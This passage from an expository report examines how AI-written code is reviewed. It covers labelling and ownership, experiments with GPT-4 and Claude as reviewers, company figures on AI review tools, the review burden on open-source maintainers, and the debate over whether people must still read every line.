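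A provenance label takes seconds to add, but the labelling experiments gave only mixed evidence that it helps. A label may be more useful if it also records what a person has checked. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) disclose in *More Effort or a Different Model?*, a study of AI code reviewers, that an AI agent computed every statistic and drafted the manuscript. They report that each of them checked 30 of the study's 90 patches, and that no person checked the classification of the AI reviews in one part of the study. A sceptical reader can use this disclosure to decide what to check first.

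Naming a human owner for each change also takes little effort, and reviewers want it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 42% of respondents said that before reviewing AI-written code, they looked for evidence that a known person would maintain it. Without an owner, maintenance falls to whoever runs the underlying systems. The technology publication Every reports that this is happening at OpenAI, where staff throughout the company now build applications on shared data infrastructure. Tang, whose infrastructure team has to deal with these applications when they fail, said "nobody owns it anymore except us."

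Naming an owner doesn't show that the owner understands the code. Jarmak argues that a team should assign responsibility only to people who have control, and an owner who can object to a change but not stop it lacks control. The owner may also be the only person involved. In a study that Vaughan (2026) summarises in another post, a single developer both reviewed and committed the agent's work in 78.9% of agents' pull requests. Recording that developer as the owner would make it clear whom to call after a failure, but it wouldn't add a second reviewer.

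### AI reviewers in experiments

An AI reviewer can read every line of every change, so it might make up for human reviewers' limited attention. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* tested whether one helps a human reviewer. The researchers planted 48 issues, from duplicated code to logic bugs, in short Java and Python programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. In a third of the reviews, the developer started from scratch. In another third, they started from a GPT-4 review, which they could edit. In the rest, they started from a supposedly automated review that listed every planted issue.

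| Starting point | Share of planted issues in the final review | Issues of any kind reported (average) | Different lines commented on, all reviews together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% (median) | 7.7 | 484 |
| GPT-4's review | 50% (median) | 11.8 | 371 |
| Complete review | Usually 100% | 9.6 | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews had flagged an average of 42% of the planted issues, and the developers added few of their own. The developers did report more issues in total, but the extra ones were mostly minor. They saved no time, even with the complete review, because they had to work out what each comment meant and check it against the code.

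GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model would flag more. But developers may still concentrate on the places that the automated review has already marked. If so, a better tool will raise the total number of defects found, while people will become less likely to find the defects it misses. The researchers suggest showing the automated review only after the reviewer has submitted their own comments. This should preserve an independent reading, but it wouldn't save the reviewer time, and the experiment didn't test it.

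By contrast, Fregnan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which seeing an existing comment about a bug didn't lead reviewers to look for more bugs of that type and overlook others. Perhaps people still feel responsible for searching when they see a single comment, but think the search is finished when they see a full review.

Newer models still miss bugs when they lack the relevant knowledge. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments with five Python functions, each containing one planted bug. Claude's detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much a reviewer had to know about the subject. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between known values. In all five runs, Claude questioned whether the values were in order and then declared the implementation correct. The experimenter then tested four tools built on models from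 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 100 runs, and detection rates again ranged from 0% to 100%.

Five functions are far too few to estimate an average detection rate, but the pattern makes sense because no reviewer, human or AI, can tell from the code alone that the shop wanted to discount orders of exactly £100. Giving the AI reviewer the shop's written rule would make that bug easy to catch.

AI referees can check material that human referees skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, including reviews by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 and Claude 4.5. The AI systems opened the authors' code and reported errors in it. One scientist said that a human referee wouldn't have opened the raw code, where the AI had found a discrepancy that could invalidate the paper's core data. But someone then has to confirm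 these findings. One expert admitted not having gone through all of the code, and some findings were checked with Claude Code, which is also an AI system.

### AI reviewers at work

Zhong and colleagues found that developers on GitHub adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those made by human reviewers. The adopted AI suggestions also increased the size and complexity of the code more than the adopted human ones did. Someone still has to read the rejected suggestions, some of which may be correct but too trivial to act on. Over 95% of the AI reviewers' comments proposed improvements or pointed out defects, while human reviewers also asked questions and shared knowledge.

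The AI companies report much better results with their own tools. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) announced a product in which several agents search a pull request for bugs, check one another's findings and rank them by severity. Anthropic's code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year, and review had become a bottleneck. The share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% before it used the tool to 54% afterwards. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. In one case, the tool flagged a one-line change that would have broken a live service's login system, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught it.

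A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, so reviewing the forty changes in the earlier example would cost $600 to $1,000. That is cheap compared with 218 hours of prevented losses, if the tool catches defects at a rate close to a careful person's. Anthropic's figures don't settle this, because they don't include a rate of missed defects. The 1% also excludes false alarms that engineers ignore without marking, and Anthropic is selling the tool. The tool doesn't approve changes; the company leaves that decision to a person.

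*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that a model was reviewing all of OpenAI's internal pull requests by late 2025, and that more than 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's own account, adds that authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the comments. The tool's developers put precision ahead of recall, accepting more missed defects in exchange for fewer false alarms. This was reasonable, because people learn to ignore a tool that often raises false alarms. But it also means that a lack of comments is only weak evidence that the code has no defects. The tool was also part of the same Codex model that generated code, so the two may miss the same mistakes.

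Both companies' figures measure what happens after the tool comments, but a case study by OpenAI and its customer Datadog comes closer to measuring missed defects. Datadog rebuilt old pull requests that had contributed to service failures and ran Codex on them as if it were part of the original review. In about 22% of the incidents, the engineers responsible said Codex's feedback would have made a difference. Human reviewers had approved all of these changes, so Codex found risks they had missed. But the engineers already knew what had gone wrong, which makes a vague warning seem more useful than it would have been at the time. The sample contained only harmful changes, so the study can't show how often Codex would have flagged harmless ones.

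In July 2026, OpenAI said that its weekly pull requests had more than doubled since the fourth quarter, according to Plushcap's *July 2026 Summaries* (2026). The company recommends that teams add a file of short review rules to each project, to tell the AI reviewer, for example, which interfaces a change must not break. This takes little effort and supplies some of the knowledge the reviewer lacks. In a study that *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites, Google's developers used machine-generated edits to deal with 7.5% of reviewers' comments, which saves the author time but leaves the reading to the reviewer.

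*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public records of code review in the open-source projects of 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor submitted, so it seems to come from a few prolific people. Among contributors classed as operating fleets of agents, the rate was below 30%. The companies may review their internal code differently.

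### Who bears the cost?

When an agent can write a change in minutes, the reviewer may do more work than the person who submitted it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 26% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem. One respondent objected to a practice that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

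Many respondents therefore require submitters to do some of the work first. Two thirds require tests to pass before they start reviewing an AI-written change, and 57% require a clear description. The most common reasons to postpone or skip a review were a vague, generic description (65%), a very large change that nobody had split (51%) and missing tests for new behaviour (51%). These conditions take almost no effort from the reviewer. They also take little from someone using an agent, which can write the tests and a fluent description, so they filter out careless submissions better than mistaken ones.

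A contributor's understanding of a change is harder to fake. For suspicious submissions from newcomers, the most popular condition, chosen by 56% of respondents, was that the contributor show they understand the change before anyone reviews it. How a newcomer responded to feedback was highly or extremely influential for 82% of respondents, compared with 23% for an active GitHub profile. Others proposed evidence suited to the change, such as a rollback plan for a change to a database. These findings reflect what reviewers say they do, and no trial has tested any of these measures.

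Open-source projects have begun to write such conditions down. Hora and Robbes, cited in the survey paper, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of these policies, 78% allow AI-assisted contributions, 74% require human involvement, and 51% require disclosure. Another study cited in the survey paper found more disclosure and richer review discussions in projects that had adopted a policy, but this may be because conscientious maintainers are more likely to write one.

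Some projects have gone further and restricted who can contribute. In January 2026, the drawing-software company tldraw began automatically closing pull requests from outsiders. The following month, the developer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a tool that lets a project accept contributions only from people a trusted member has vouched for. Rejecting all outside contributions saves the most reviewing time, but it turns away good ones too. Vouching still lets some outsiders contribute, but it relies on reputation, which doesn't show whether their next change is safe. The contributor who planted the malicious code in xz would easily have found someone to vouch for them.

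The flood of submissions may already be making it harder for honest newcomers to get their changes merged. In a study of 294 projects cited by the survey paper, the share of one-time contributors' changes that were merged was 18% lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. This figure can't distinguish between maintainers rejecting worse work and maintainers giving strangers less of a chance.

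### Does a person have to read every line?

Software teams now disagree about whether a person must read all the code they ship. Dan Shapiro's scale of AI-assisted programming, which Willison describes on his weblog, runs from autocompletion to a "dark software factory". In the middle, a developer reviews every line the model writes. Further along, people discuss specifications and plans, and agents do the rest.

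OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a team that left most code review to agents. The team started with an empty project in August 2025 and had agents build it. Five months later, the project contained about a million lines, from roughly 1,500 pull requests. People could review these but didn't have to. Reading all the code carefully, at 220 lines an hour, would have taken about 4,500 hours, or more than five people working full time for the five months. Requiring that would have largely wasted the agents' speed.

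Teams that no longer read every line can also argue that compulsory reading may not be careful reading. Reviewers in Baum and colleagues' experiment found about a third of the defects in large changes, even though they were trying to find them. Anthropic says its customers' pull requests often get "skims rather than deep reads". A rule that a person must read everything is impossible to enforce, because an approval looks the same whether or not the reviewer read the whole change. Vaughan (2026) notes that at the company that He and colleagues studied, automated review overtook human review without a rise in the share of reverts.

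Those who want people to keep reading the code reply that the other checks aren't yet good enough to use alone. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI take this view of AI-written code in general. They write that "we cannot assume that code-generating systems are trustworthy or correct" and present automated review as one layer of protection among several. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed their tests. Reverts also don't reveal slow damage, such as duplicated functions or a security hole that nobody has exploited yet. People who stop reading the code may lose the knowledge they need to write its specifications or repair it in an emergency, although nobody has measured how fast that happens.

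In another study summarised by Vaughan (2026), which covered 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects, faster review with AI did not necessarily mean better review. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Tag now lands 65% of that team's product-engineering pull requests, but that share does not show how many of them a person read.

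The two sides need not disagree as much in practice as they do in principle. The arguments for not reading are strongest for code that does little harm when it fails and that the team can quickly repair, while those for reading are strongest for code that handles payments and passwords. Based on the figures in the forty-change example, a person should read the high-risk changes twice and skip most of the low-risk ones. A better estimate of how many defects slip through when only machines review could change this recommendation.

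A company could test whether careful human reading reduces serious defects in low-risk changes that have passed automated review. It could have people read a random half of these changes, then compare the serious defects that surface in each half over the following months. If 2% of the unread changes and 1% of the read ones had such a defect, about 2,300 changes in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Google's developers were making more changes than that each day in 2018.
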